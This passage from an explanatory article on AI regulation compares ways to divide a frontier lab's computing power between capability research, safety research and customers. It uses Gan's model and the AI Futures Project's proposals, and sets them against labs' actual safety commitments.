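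Customers lose less if the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. The lab then learns for only 7.5 months. After that it gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose about 4 percent of five years of services, and the remaining risk is again 8 percent. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore greatly benefit customers as well as the regulator.

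### If safety research is less productive

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The example also assumes that regulation based on risk assessments could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. The Project said it was highly uncertain about these numbers.

Gan added assumptions of his own. He treated the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause, and worked out from this that a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of later danger. Nobody has measured that figure, and the two promises depend heavily on it:

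| Productivity compared with the scenario | Minimum time to meet the ceiling | Can the lab keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | Yes |
| 69% | 25 months | Yes, but only just |
| 60% | 29 months | Unknown |
| 50% | 34 months | No |
| 25% | 69 months | No |

How long safety knowledge stays useful also matters. If half of what the lab learns at the start no longer applies to the final models, the lab can keep both promises by learning first only if research is about 7 percent more productive than in the scenario.

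A regulator who insisted on the ceiling anyway could make things worse. Gan simulates a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling and moves the freed chips to safety. If productivity is half what was assumed, the lab finishes some stages 25 months late. If it is a quarter, the delay is 52 months, and the total chance of catastrophe is 20 percentage points higher than at full speed because the lab spends more months running dangerous models.

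Fixing the shares of computing power avoids the long delays. Under one such rule, the lab gives 7.7 percent to capability research, 25 percent to safety research and the rest to customers, and it always finishes after 30 months. Gan compares this rule with full speed, adjusting the danger so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The rule lowers that risk by 59 percentage points if safety research is as productive as assumed, and by 15 points if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5 points. Fixed shares therefore seem the safer choice for a regulator who knows little about how well safety research works, as long as it works at least a little.

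### What labs have promised and what they disclose

The rule with fixed shares is close to one that the AI Futures Project has proposed. In its example, leading American labs would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since much work mixes the two. The Project proposes making labs publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share, with limited exceptions. A lab that used the safety share for capability research would pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. But labs might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

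The Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent once the rules worked well, whereas Gan's best schedule falls from more than a third to 5 percent. They differ partly because Gan assumes that a regulator can enforce the shares from the first day, while the Project expects to need time to learn how. A trial at 5 percent that began well before AI fully automates coding would give the regulator that time and still allow a high share when the dangerous period starts.

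The Project's deeper reservation about fixed shares is that they slow development mainly at lower levels of capability. It thinks extra time is worth less at that stage, because smarter AI could do more of the safety research later. It would prefer a direct limit on risk, such as 1 percent per company per month, if independent assessors could estimate the risk well enough.

Labs' own commitments have been smaller and harder to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

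OpenAI promised safety research a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023. If its total has tripled every year since, that amount was less than 1 percent of the total by 2026. A fixed amount is front-loaded in the sense that its share falls over time, but even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share would have become small before the most capable models arrived.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. The only recent figure for what a lab actually does comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety received about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026. These proposals and figures use different bases, but most can be put roughly on the same one:

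| Plan or figure | Safety's share of all research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in 2026 | 6% |
| Gan's lab at full speed | 9% |
| Gan's best constant share | 23% |
| Bengio and colleagues' minimum | 33% (of money) |
| Gan's best schedule, at the start | Over 40% |
| AI Futures Project's example | 83% |

Anthropic would have to nearly quadruple its share to match even Gan's constant schedule. The 6 percent figure may understate its effort, because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips. The figure also covers only one week and relies on labels that staff applied as best they could.

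The White House accord of September 2026 requires no minimum share for safety research, and one would be difficult to check at present. Anthropic says it plans and assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so an auditor would first have to get the company to record how much goes to safety.
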